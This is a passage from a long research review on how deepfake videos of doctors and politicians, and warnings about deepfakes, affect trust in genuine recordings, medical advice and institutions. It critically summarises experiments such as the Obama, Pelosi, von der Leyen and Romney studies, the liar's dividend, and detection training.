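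The content of the advice mattered about as much. Participants who read advice that fitted common expectations rated its credibility at 3.46, while those who read accurate but surprising advice, such as that the chest discomfort was probably acid reflux, rated it at 3.12. The gap was 0.48 points for chest discomfort and 0.20 for cholesterol. This gives fakers an advantage regardless of video quality, because they can choose claims that sound right, while real doctors sometimes have to give surprising advice.

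Landrum and colleagues also measured scepticism about medicine, with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical people rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18) and the human nurse as less benevolent (−0.13). According to the abstract, they also rated the human nurse as less competent, but that correlation (−0.08) was not statistically significant. Scepticism had no clear link with ratings of ChatGPT's competence, so these people didn't simply prefer AI.

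Landrum and colleagues suggest that AI may shift trust in health advice between sources rather than reduce it everywhere. Their correlation of 0.18 fits this idea, but it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ratings, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. They also measured each person only once, so they can't show that anyone's trust changed. Because they excluded everyone who failed to identify the source correctly, the study is about openly labelled AI, which may appeal to sceptics in a way that a fake doctor wouldn't.

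A medical title may raise trust in some messages more than others. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants read written answers to medical questions labeled "Doctor", "AI" or "Doctor assisted by AI". They trusted accurate AI-written answers more under the "Doctor" label than under either of the others. The label made no detectable difference to trust in inaccurate AI answers. If the same is true of videos, an invented expert gains the most trust from posing as a doctor when giving sound advice, and could later use that trust to sell something, though the experiment didn't test this later step.

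Appearance matters too, and seems to affect judgments of AI-generated and real doctors in much the same way. In *Credibility of AI generated and human video doctors*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in the Chinese city of Changsha about doctors presenting online health videos. One group of 294 people rated AI-generated images of doctors aged 25, 40 and 60, and another 300 people rated photographs of real people of similar ages and looks. On a scale from 3 to 15, both groups gave a median rating of 14 to the oldest doctor and 12 to the middle one. The median for the youngest was 10 for the AI image and 11 for the photograph.

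The typical gap between the oldest and youngest doctor was 3 points in both phases, which weakens Liu and colleagues' conclusion that AI doctors can help patients avoid age stereotypes. They based it on a smaller age gap among heavy social media users in the AI phase. But the phases used separate samples without random assignment, and the second group used social media more intensively, so small differences between them mean little. It is still informative that participants rated the AI-generated doctors almost as highly as the real ones, because they could tell which were AI-generated. The ratings also suggest that an impersonator would benefit from making a fake expert look about 60.

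### How an unnoticed fake can harm real doctors

A viewer who mistakes a fake doctor for a real one learns nothing about impostors, so the fake can't make that viewer suspicious of doctors in the way a news report about deepfakes might. It can harm real doctors only indirectly. It may make a doctor look greedy, as Jonathan Shaw feared, contradict what real doctors say, or give advice that fails.

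The effect of a contradiction depends heavily on whether the viewer has spotted the fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient expects their own doctor to be right about a drug 90% of the time and an online doctor 80% of the time. The two then disagree about whether to keep taking it, so exactly one is right. If their errors are independent, the chance that only the patient's doctor is right is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, and the chance that only the online doctor is right is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. The patient should now be 69% sure of their own doctor (0.18 out of 0.26), down from 90%.

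If a patient knows that the online doctor is an impostor, and that impostors are right 20% of the time, the same calculation uses 0.9 × 0.8 and 0.1 × 0.2, and the patient ends up 97% sure that the real doctor is right. The same video therefore raises confidence in the real doctor if the patient recognizes it as fake, but lowers that confidence if the patient believes it is genuine.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Disagrees*, tested how a conflicting second opinion affects trust, though that opinion came from an openly artificial source. In an online session, 135 US adults discussed everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

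When CareBot disagreed, participants saw the medical question as more uncertain, which was associated with lower trust in the doctor. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but the doctor lazier. (*AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, Penn State's own account, instead links the perceived laziness to disagreement.) These effects depended on how human the doctor seemed, and more than half of the participants found Dr. Alex human-like.

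This is the best evidence that conflicting advice can lower trust in a doctor, but it isn't very strong because the sample was small and the "doctor" was software. A fake doctor on Facebook might do more damage than CareBot because it speaks with a doctor's authority, or less because the real doctor hasn't invited its opinion and may never hear about it unless the patient raises it, as Shaw's patient did.

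Some videos attack patients' own doctors as well as contradicting medical advice. In *This is Medical Advice*, the blogger codysumter critiqued a 44-minute video from a channel fronted by a "Dr. Claire". The video cited a supposedly weeks-old study of 15,000 adults over 75, but the nearest real study the blogger could find was almost 15 years old and covered 2,340 people over 65. The video spent nearly 17 minutes on patient stories, which the blogger thought served to shift viewers' trust from their own doctors to the channel.

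An experiment on an open attack on medical science found no such damage to trust. Till (2025), in *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, randomly assigned 470 German-speaking adults to five groups. Four groups watched a four-minute clip in which a real YouTube influencer claims that medical science rests on lies, starting with Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch's work on infectious disease. Three of those groups also read user comments, some of which criticised him. The control group watched another influencer explain how to shine shoes.

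Participants then rated their trust in scientists on a five-point scale. The control group averaged 3.57 and the other four groups between 3.78 and 3.85, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.26). In an exploratory analysis, Till pooled the four groups that had seen the attack and found that they trusted scientists more than the control group did, but were less interested in research. Till suggests that the video may have provoked people into defending science.

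That reaction is plausible for this sample of unpaid volunteers with a strong interest in science, but less so for the public at large. The volunteers found the influencer untrustworthy (between 1.37 and 1.64 out of 5, against 3.98 for the man with the shoes), so they may have dismissed the message. A fake doctor who says the same things would start with far more credibility. The study shows that an outsider's attack on medicine can fail with an audience friendly to science, but not how that audience would respond to someone who appears to be a doctor.

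Fake videos can leave people with false beliefs that a real doctor then has to deal with. In *Effects of Health related Deepfakes on Misperceptions*, an online experiment about cancer prevention, deepfakes with picture and sound produced more false beliefs than written disinformation did. The deepfakes didn't make people more willing to check the facts, and people for whom the topic was especially relevant became less willing. If these people are patients, a clinician may be the first person to contradict what they saw.

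None of these studies measures the harm from failed advice, which is the hardest to trace. A woman who buys a probiotic because a video seems to show a professor recommending it might blame the shop, the professor or doctors in general when it does nothing. Or she might not notice that it failed, since symptoms such as hot flushes come and go without treatment. Any loss of trust would also appear weeks after the video, so a one-session experiment would miss it.

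### When people know that AI is involved

Patients who know they are watching an AI copy of a doctor don't necessarily trust it less. Of the 27 people in the eye-surgery study who answered a second survey after their operations, 25 said knowing the video was AI-generated did not affect how they saw its content.

*Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) describes a talking copy of a plastic surgeon, built at the Mayo Clinic in Florida. The copy answered spoken questions with responses his team had approved in advance. The 30 patients who tried it already knew the surgeon, and the researchers told them it was an AI replica. All of them rated it trustworthy, and 86.6% recognised it as their surgeon.

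Eighteen of the patients had seen deepfakes before. They rated the avatar's usability, trustworthiness and engagement 5–10% higher than the others did, whereas general scepticism would have lowered their ratings. According to the results section, these differences were not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents them as a finding. The same patients were 26% less likely to think they would have mistaken the avatar for a real person if they hadn't been told, and that difference was significant. So experience with deepfakes may have made them better at noticing one without making them trust it less.

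The study provides limited evidence because it included only 30 well-educated patients, who each received $100. People who have seen deepfakes are probably more comfortable with technology, and the deepfakes they had seen may have been celebrity parodies, not fake doctors selling supplements. According to the abstract, openness about the AI also "enhanced" trust, but the study can't show this because the researchers told every participant about the AI and so had no uninformed group for comparison.

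People trust doctors they don't know less when those doctors advertise their use of AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults invented advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements were identical except that some said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, doctors whose advertisements didn't mention AI scored 3.88 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.66 for those who used it for administration, 3.62 for diagnosis and 3.61 for treatment. Doctors who used AI were also rated lower for competence and empathy, and willingness to book an appointment with them was between 3.15 and 3.32, compared with 3.61 for doctors whose advertisements didn't mention AI.

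These effects concern real doctors who use AI, not impostors, and Reis and colleagues call them relatively small. Still, a mention of AI can lower trust in a doctor even when nobody has deceived anyone. Using AI for paperwork lowered trust almost as much as using it for treatment, so people may have been reacting to the word "AI" as much as to any risk. A doctor who warns patients about a deepfake also associates their own name with AI, and a patient who doesn't know the doctor well could react in a similar way.

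## Does seeing deepfakes make people doubt genuine recordings?

The patients who watched AI copies of their own surgeons had a clinic to explain what they were seeing. Someone who comes across a fake doctor on Facebook has no such help, and may not learn for weeks, if ever, that the video is fake. Researchers have tried to recreate the Facebook viewer's experience, mostly with politicians and the news. They have measured whether a fake makes viewers uncertain, whether viewers then trust the media less, and what viewers think of the person in the fake. They have rarely asked the same viewers to judge both genuine and fake clips, so most of the results can show a loss of trust but not whether viewers got better or worse at telling the two apart.

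### Uncertainty after a fake Obama

In 2018 the news site BuzzFeed published a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to call Donald Trump a crude name. Partway through, the screen splits to show the comedian Jordan Peele supplying Obama's voice. In an experiment published in 2020, researchers in Britain randomly assigned 2,005 people to watch one of three versions of the video. Two versions, 4 and 26 seconds long, stopped before Peele appeared. The third was the full 70-second video, which shows how the trick works. The researchers then asked participants whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

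About one person in six said yes, whichever version they had seen (14.9% after the shortest clip, 16.4% after the longer one and 16.9% after the full video). More people answered "I don't know" after the two short clips (35.1% and 36.9%) than after the full video (27.5%). All three "I don't know" figures are probably too high, because the question said "ever" and nobody can be sure what Obama has said in private. But this affects the three groups alike, so stopping before the reveal does seem to have left more people uncertain without deceiving more of them.

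The researchers also asked people how much they trusted political news on social media, on a four-point scale. Those who had answered "I don't know" about Obama scored 0.175 points lower than the rest, even after the researchers adjusted for how much people had trusted such news before the video. The researchers concluded that deepfakes lower trust in news indirectly, by making people uncertain.

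That conclusion rests on a mediation estimate, which multiplies the sizes of two links in a chain:

effect through uncertainty = (clip → uncertainty) × (uncertainty → trust) = 0.085 × (−0.175) ≈ −0.015

The 0.085 means that seeing a clip without the reveal raised the chance of an "I don't know" by 8.5 percentage points. Clips were assigned at random, so the clip very likely caused the increase. The −0.175 is weaker evidence of cause, because nobody assigned people at random to be uncertain. People who answer "I don't know" may be more cautious than others, or less interested in politics, and either trait could also affect their trust in the news. Earlier distrust of social media news does not explain the link, since people who had it were no more likely to end up uncertain.

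Random assignment does establish the total difference in trust between the groups, through uncertainty and all other routes combined. The estimate for the other routes was +0.005, which brings the total to about −0.01, a hundredth of a step, with a margin of error several times larger. People who saw a deceptive clip therefore trusted social media news about as much as people who saw the full video.

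Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, point out that the experiment did not include a group that saw no deepfake. Without one, if the groups had differed in trust, the short clips might have lowered it or the reveal might have raised it.

### After people learn that a clip was fake

In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024) studied the moment when people discover that they have been fooled. They gave 951 people in Germany a real or deepfake news item as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. Participants answered questions about credibility before and after learning whether their item was genuine.

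Among people who had seen or heard a fake, the credibility of media fell in all three formats after the reveal. It didn't fall in the control group, whose item was real. This is stronger evidence than the Obama experiment provides, because the researchers measured the same people before and after and had a control group. The ratings seem to cover more than the clip itself, since *On being fooled* (Greber, Weikmann and Nikolaou, 2022), the plan for the experiment, describes a concern about "the credibility of media artifacts in general".

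It may be quite reasonable for someone who has just failed to spot a fake to rate audio and video lower, because they have learned that fakes, or at least good ones, may be more common than they thought. The experiment can't show whether participants would then doubt the right clips, since they didn't go on to judge a new set of real and fake ones. They also answered right after the reveal, when the embarrassment was fresh.

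The procedure also lowered people's confidence in their ability to tell real from fake, even among those given an authentic item. Taking part in a study about deepfakes seems to have been enough to unsettle them, which suggests that people can start doubting themselves without seeing a fake.

These participants were in a similar position to the friend's wife, who nearly believed David Taylor-Robinson's "thermometer leg" clip until her daughter corrected her. The German results suggest that she might now be warier of video and perhaps of voice recordings. They don't show whether her view of professors changed, because the researchers asked about media.

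### What a fake does to the person it copies

A fake can harm the person whose face it uses even when viewers don't believe it. Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and three colleagues tested this in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some participants watched a genuine political address and others a deepfake (Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*). In the American fake, Representative Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma appeared to give an extremist speech against immigrants. Participants answered questions at the start, two days later, and three days after that.

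Viewers in both countries found the fakes much less believable than the genuine addresses, but they still thought less of Pelosi and Buma afterwards. Supporters' opinions fell the most, mainly because opponents' opinions were already so low. The damage to the politicians' reputations had largely faded by the last survey. Americans who saw the fake twice thought even less of Pelosi, though they didn't find it more believable. Participants' own political views didn't change. For example, Americans who watched the Pelosi fake did not view the riot more favorably.

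A smaller experiment gives a better idea of the size of the harm. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, randomly assigned 802 Austrians to see one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One carried a genuine interview clip about Christianity in Europe. The other three used false captions, simple editing or a deepfake to suggest that she wanted only Christian refugees from Ukraine. Participants gave ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

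| Post | How credible the post was | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Clip edited with simple tools, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The article prints 2.37 for the deepfake's credibility, but its confidence intervals fit only 2.73, so somebody seems to have swapped two digits.)

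The deepfake was the least credible post, yet it was the only one that significantly lowered ratings of von der Leyen's integrity. The drop was modest, at about half a point or 0.30 standard deviations. The deepfake and the edited clip also raised belief in the false claim about her. No version significantly raised belief in three other false statements about the EU and its politicians in general. The genuine clip scored slightly below the midpoint of the credibility scale, so participants weren't inclined to believe much of what they saw on Facebook.

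An earlier study by Hameleers and colleagues, *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), found something similar comparing plausible and implausible fakes of a prominent Democrat. The 1,187 American and Dutch participants judged the plausible fake much more credible, but the implausible one harmed the politician's standing more.

It isn't clear why a clip that people disbelieve should hurt anyone. *Beyond Credibility* draws on a theory that memories come from many sources, including pictures, and that people can mistake what a false picture showed for something that happened. If this were the main cause, the harm should last or grow as people forget where the memory came from. In the experiment with Pelosi and Buma, the harm shrank within days, which looks more like a passing emotional reaction.

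Patients who see through a fake of their doctor may therefore still think a little less of the doctor for a while. Jonathan Shaw, who appeared to call other doctors "idiots", was in much the same position as Pelosi, because the remark was both offensive and out of character. His long-standing patients had the most goodwill to lose, as the politicians' supporters did. Most cloned doctors are probably at less risk, because a seller who wants to use a doctor's authority has a reason to keep the doctor likeable, and recommending a probiotic is much less offensive than praising a riot. But the same viewer may see a fake many times if it stays online for six weeks, as Taylor-Robinson's did, and the harm may have no time to fade.

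A deepfake that lowers trust in one doctor does not necessarily lower trust in the profession. *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes*, by Dobber, Metoui and colleagues, describes an experiment with 278 participants that tested a deepfake of a politician. Viewers' opinion of the politician fell significantly, but their opinion of his party stayed close to the control group's. Fewer than 15% of participants doubted that the video was authentic, so most viewers apparently believed he had said it and still didn't think less of his party.

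People know a profession, like a political party, through many members over many years, so one member's bad behaviour is a small part of what they know. But a sample of 278 could easily miss a small effect on the party. And seeing one fake politician is different from seeing ten different doctors selling supplements, which gives a patient some reason to suspect that doctors in general do this.

### Calling a genuine recording fake

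Deepfakes can also make genuine recordings less convincing, because they help people deny the truth. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) coined the term "liar's dividend" for this effect and described two ways it works. An accused person can produce a fake recording that contradicts the accusation, which is risky if anyone can expose it, or can simply claim that the genuine recording is fake. Chesney and Citron argued that the second method works better as the public learns more about deepfakes, so the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public".

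*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether such denials work. Participants either read about or watched videos of real insensitive or embarrassing remarks by four politicians, two from each party. In four of the experiments, they then saw either no response from the politician or a false claim that the story was misinformation. Some of these claims stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and others blamed political opponents.

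Both kinds of claim raised support for the politician when made in response to written stories. The first kind raised it by 0.19 standard deviations in an experiment in February 2021 and by 0.24 in a repeat in November 2022. Blaming opponents raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response to the written story said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim.

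The claims mostly failed against video. The only exception was in the 2022 experiment, where blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. This may be an early sign of what Chesney and Citron predicted, since the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. But the 2022 experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited participants through a different company. Schiff and colleagues can't say which difference mattered. The claims also differed between video and text, because a politician shown on video had to say someone had made a deepfake, while a politician in a written story only had to say the story was false.

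Trust in the media did not generally fall when the politician called a scandal fake. The denials also did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, even when they raised support for the politician. Some people who backed the politician therefore seem to have believed the story anyway and treated the denial as permission to overlook it.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it premature to conclude that politicians cannot discredit genuine video by calling it fake. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their speech, and asked them to imagine that it came with an allegation of drunkenness. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the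 two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they called the clip a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

The apology probably accounts for much of this very large gap, because apologising meant admitting the offence. Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the genuine clips as more likely to be manipulated, by 0.94 of a point on average. In the mediation analysis, however, this accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gain in leadership ratings, about a sixth. Schiff and colleagues had compared denial with silence, so the two sets of results for video aren't in direct conflict. Falsely claiming that a clip is a deepfake may help someone more than confessing, even if it helps little compared with saying nothing.

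The deepfake claim had no significant effect on general trust in the media. People who thought the clip was manipulated did trust the media less, with a correlation of −0.20, but the causation could run in either direction, since people who distrust the media are probably quicker to call a clip fake. The null result is also weak evidence of no effect, because the sample was large enough to detect only effects of about 0.42 standard deviations or more. The difference in trust was around a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The experiments by Schiff and colleagues, with thousands of participants, are much better evidence that falsely calling a clip a deepfake once does not change general trust.

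Grohmann's participants didn't know the people in the clips and had no stake in the outcome, so they are also reasonably similar to strangers who watch a dishonest doctor make the same denial online.

### Real footage dismissed in Ukraine and Sudan

Outside the laboratory, people call genuine recordings fake without any politician prompting them. Twomey and colleagues analysed 1,231 posts on Twitter (now X) from the first seven months of 2022 that mentioned deepfakes together with Ukraine, Zelensky or Putin. Sixty posts called real media fake, while 11 correctly identified a deepfake. In 85 posts, fear of deepfakes had undermined the writer's trust in footage from the war, and some of these writers rejected all of it.

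In one genuine video of Putin, a glitch made his hand seem to pass through a microphone. Many users took this as proof of a deepfake, and some decided he was gravely ill or in hiding. Others called the whole war a deepfake. The mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each held a video call with someone they mistook for the mayor of Kyiv. Reports described the caller as a deepfake, but Twomey and colleagues think the hoaxers more likely reused old clips or altered the lip movements.

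The ratio of 60 to 11 doesn't show that people judged clips badly, because convincing deepfakes of the war were rare and genuine clips were common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people see 1,000 genuine clips and 10 fakes, wrongly reject 3% of the genuine clips and catch 90% of the fakes. They will make 30 false accusations and 9 correct ones, despite judging nearly all the clips correctly. The search terms also selected people who were talking about deepfakes, so the posts can't show how common such doubt was among everyone who followed the war.

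Evidence from wartime Sudan suggests that doubt depends on what people want to be true. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examines the case of Mubarak Ardol, a politician who falsely claimed that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Of 105 popular comments on his statement, 91.4% rejected it and 1.9% accepted it. Many commenters argued that no AI of the time could have produced the recording's inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. Others cited his reputation.

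Commenters said less about AI when the recording really was fake. When a voice clone of the army's leader seemed to order an attack on civilians, 82.1% of 106 comments rejected the post and 9.4% trusted it. Only about a tenth of the reasons given were about AI, compared with about a third in Ardol's case. Most were about the man who had posted the recording or his account of events. Some commenters believed the recording was genuine and defended what the general had supposedly said.

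The largest case of misplaced doubt concerned the paramilitary leader known as Hemedti. Supporters of the army spread rumours that he was dead and that later videos of him were AI-generated. In a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, 378 people had seen a video of him after hearing the rumour of his death. Only 52.6% of them believed the video was real. The other 47.4% either distrusted it or were unsure, and the survey does not separate the two. Mohamed thinks that many people wanted Hemedti dead, either as a punishment or because it might end the war, and that deepfakes gave them a reason to dismiss evidence that he was alive.

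Mohamed inferred beliefs from small samples of the most-liked comments, which may reflect loyalty or mockery as much as belief. Still, both cases suggest that people believed what suited them. Ardol's denial failed because his critics did not want to excuse him, and Hemedti's enemies doubted a real video because they wanted to believe the rumour.

### How far this applies to doctors

The political results are probably too pessimistic about doctors, most of whom don't have committed opponents and supporters as politicians do. This applies especially to denials that work by blaming the other side. But a patient who doesn't want to take a statin or give up smoking could still dismiss a genuine video of a cardiologist as AI, just as Hemedti's enemies dismissed genuine video of him. Such patients would doubt unwelcome advice but still trust welcome advice, including advice from fakes.

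Patients can also meet their doctors, whereas voters rarely meet politicians such as Pelosi. Ardol's critics could judge his recording partly because they knew how he and his circle talked, and a regular patient knows something about how their doctor talks. More importantly, a patient can raise a suspicious clip at the next appointment, as Shaw's patient did about metformin. The political results should therefore apply best to doctors viewers know only from a screen, such as a specialist in a news interview or a stranger in a first video consultation.

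People usually trust doctors more than politicians, which could either limit the damage from a deepfake or increase it. That trust gives viewers a reason to reject a clip in which a respected doctor behaves badly, but disbelief didn't fully protect Pelosi, Buma or von der Leyen. Supporters' opinions also fell further than opponents' because they started higher, and patients who admire their doctor start with a high opinion too.

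The experiments suggest that deepfakes lower trust in recordings more than trust in institutions. The clearest general loss was in the credibility of audio and video among people who had just learned that they were fooled. Opinions of a politician's party held steady, and trust in the media as a whole mostly did too. This pattern is consistent with fake doctors making people doubt medical videos without changing their view of medicine, but a political party is a rough stand-in for a profession, and none of these researchers asked about clinicians.

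These experiments are hardest to apply to repeated exposure. Participants saw one clip, or the same clip twice, and the longest experiment lasted less than a week. Someone who follows health accounts may see dozens of fake doctors in a month and learn the truth about a few of them. Seeing the Pelosi fake a second time increased the harm, but because it was the same clip, this result gives little idea of what effect many different fake doctors would have.

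## Do warnings about deepfakes make people distrust genuine sources?

Far more people have probably heard about deepfakes of doctors than have knowingly watched one. Newspapers and medical associations keep publishing warnings about fakes that most of their readers will never see. Hearing about fakes can make people suspicious in a way that an unnoticed fake can't. An awareness effect is a change in belief or trust that comes from hearing about deepfakes, whether or not the person has seen one.

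Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, searched the five most popular US news sites in March 2021 and found about 11,700 articles on deepfakes, 62.5% of which used words like "threat" or "danger". The search was crude and picked up many irrelevant articles, but coverage was still heavy at a time when few people had seen a political deepfake. Only 4.1% of participants in the Obama experiment had come across that clip before, though it was one of the most famous.

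Someone who never meets a fake doctor gains nothing from extra suspicion and may reject good advice from real ones. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of research on health misinformation, cites studies suggesting that interventions can do more harm than good among people who haven't seen the misinformation, but it also cites reviews that found no such effect. Inexperience with AI may add to the suspicion. Mohamed suggests that people in Sudan, many of whom have little contact with AI, may overestimate what it can fake and so dismiss real recordings.

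### A warning above the video

Ternovski and colleagues tested the awareness effect directly in 2020. They showed 1,396 Americans a video of an actor playing a politician, who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the genuine recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Some participants in each half also read a warning above the clip that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say things they never said. The warning did not suggest that this particular clip was fake.

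Participants then rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to 3. The warning raised agreement by 0.5 points among those who saw the deepfake and by 0.73 among those who saw the genuine video, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the researchers had shown only the deepfake, the warning could have seemed effective, because the share who recognised the video as fake rose from 24% to 35%.

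Their second experiment used a real politician. In 2002 Mitt Romney, a Republican, said in a debate that he would protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position for his party. The researchers showed this genuine clip to 1,925 people who knew that Romney was a Republican. Of those who saw the warning, 35% thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24% of those who didn't. Later in the survey, the warned group was 14.1 percentage points less likely to answer, correctly, that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

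These are the clearest results against general warnings, but the warning appeared directly above the clip, so participants might reasonably have taken it as a hint that the clip was fake. Someone who reads about fake doctors and watches a cardiologist online a week later gets no such hint. Ternovski and colleagues say that they did not measure how quickly the effect fades, and that repeated news coverage might instead strengthen it.

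General warnings don't always make people more likely to call a video fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, a general warning did not change whether participants thought a deepfake confession was fake, though it did make them think the person less guilty. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a warning reduced the perceived reliability of a deepfake witness most when the researchers had presented that witness as highly credible. Doubt was justified in that case because the video was fake, but a warning could also reduce trust in a genuine doctor with a good reputation more than trust in a stranger.

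### Knowing that a fake is present

A warning can also be specific and true. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), Lewis, Vu and colleagues, from the Royal Society (Britain's academy of sciences) and two universities, showed five short videos of Tom Cruise to 1,093 people in the UK. One group saw only genuine videos, and 34.1% of them reported something out of the ordinary. A second group saw four genuine videos and a deepfake, and 32.9% did. People were therefore no more likely to report something odd when one of the videos was a deepfake.

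A third group read that at least one video was a deepfake, then saw the same set as the second group. Only 21.6% selected just the deepfake, while 45% selected more than one video and so mistook at least one genuine video for a deepfake. Among those who selected a single video, 39.3% were right, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

Lewis and colleagues take the false accusations as a sign that warnings may spread doubt to genuine videos. Their design can't establish this because the groups' answers aren't fairly comparable. The researchers asked the warned group which videos were deepfakes, and the other groups whether anything seemed odd. The phrase "at least one" also invited people to choose several videos.

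Better evidence of an awareness effect comes from people who had heard of deepfakes before the study. They made up about 36% of the group that saw only genuine videos, and were 14 percentage points more likely than the rest of that group to report something odd. They were not significantly better at noticing the deepfake when there was one. This is a correlation, and people who had heard of deepfakes may have been more alert to begin with, but a hint from a warning above the clip can't explain it.

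### Explaining AI without teaching people to spot it

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another watched a video on how the same tools could make a poem and a picture about a car made of potatoes. The third watched nothing. Neither video included tips on spotting AI content. All three groups then judged whether the events in eight news items, four genuine and four AI-generated, had really happened.

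People who saw the Putin video were more likely to call news false than people who saw no video. The odds ratio was 1.16, which would raise the share of "false" answers from 50% to about 54%. The increase occurred for both genuine and fake items. Both groups were close to guessing when telling the two apart, with a discernment score (d′) of 0.14 with the video and 0.12 without it. Some viewers wrote afterwards that they no longer knew "what to believe".

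The main analysis exaggerated the certainty of the increase because it treated more than 7,000 answers as independent, although each person gave eight. When Tulin and colleagues calculated the criterion for each person instead, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.117), though the shift was towards answering "false". The potato video's odds ratio of 1.11 was not significant, but it also didn't differ clearly from the Putin video's. It is therefore unclear whether the talk of disinformation mattered, or whether any demonstration of AI would have had the same small effect.

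People who were unfamiliar with generative AI were also more likely to call news false (odds ratio 1.33). This fits Mohamed's suggestion but seems to conflict with the British finding that people who knew of deepfakes were more suspicious. Both findings could be true if hearing about fakes makes people wary, while using AI tools gives them a better idea of what the tools can and can't do. Neither study tested this.

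### Whether tips can improve detection without spreading doubt

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, found a more hopeful result when they compared five kinds of short training with no training in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Participants then judged 15 images, 10 of which were AI-generated. One kind of training gave written tips on common errors in AI images, such as merged fingers, garbled text and impossible shadows, and a second added an example image to each tip. The other three, a game, a practice round with feedback, and a paragraph on how AI learns to make images, did not significantly improve detection.

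| Training | Fakes that people called fake | Real images that people called fake | Discernment (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 16.0% | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 17.0% | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| Written tips with example images | 74.3% | 20.0% | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| How AI makes images | 64.5% | 16.0% | 1.37 | 0.31 |

(The last two columns are calculations from the group averages.)

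Both sets of tips improved detection, as Geissler and colleagues conclude, since d′ rose with each, but the data don't establish their other conclusion, that the tips maintained trust in real images. They had set a loss of up to five points on real images as too small to matter, and their tests couldn't rule out a bigger one. For the tips with example images, the plausible range ran from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 9. That group also became more willing to answer "fake". If only that willingness had changed, they would have caught about 71% of the fakes, so greater suspicion probably accounts for roughly 9 of the 13 points they gained in catching fakes. The written tips without pictures improved detection less but seem to have caused less doubt.

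After two weeks, neither set of tips gave a statistically significant advantage. The tips would also help less with a deepfake video of a doctor than with these images, because someone who puts new mouth movements on real footage of a conference talk doesn't change the hands or shadows.

Several design differences could explain why this experiment produced less doubt about genuine material than the earlier ones. The tips gave people something to look for, whereas the warning above Romney's clip only gave them a reason to worry. Tone may matter too, because the neutral paragraph on how AI makes images did not change how people judged real images.

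The differences between the control groups may matter most. Everyone in Geissler's experiment learned at the start that some images might be AI-generated, so any effect of that notice would have been present in every group and invisible in the comparison between them. Ternovski's control group had no such notice before watching, and that experiment found the largest effect. The Canadian participants fall in between, since even those who saw no video had to decide whether each event had really happened. Geissler's design can therefore test whether tips add doubt among people who have already been alerted, but not how much doubt the alert itself causes.

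Some of the general scepticism in such experiments may also be an artefact of showing participants more false items than true ones, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association. That wouldn't explain Geissler's result, where doubt about real images rose little even though two thirds of the images were fake, or the Romney experiment, in which nobody saw a fake.

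### The same problem before deepfakes

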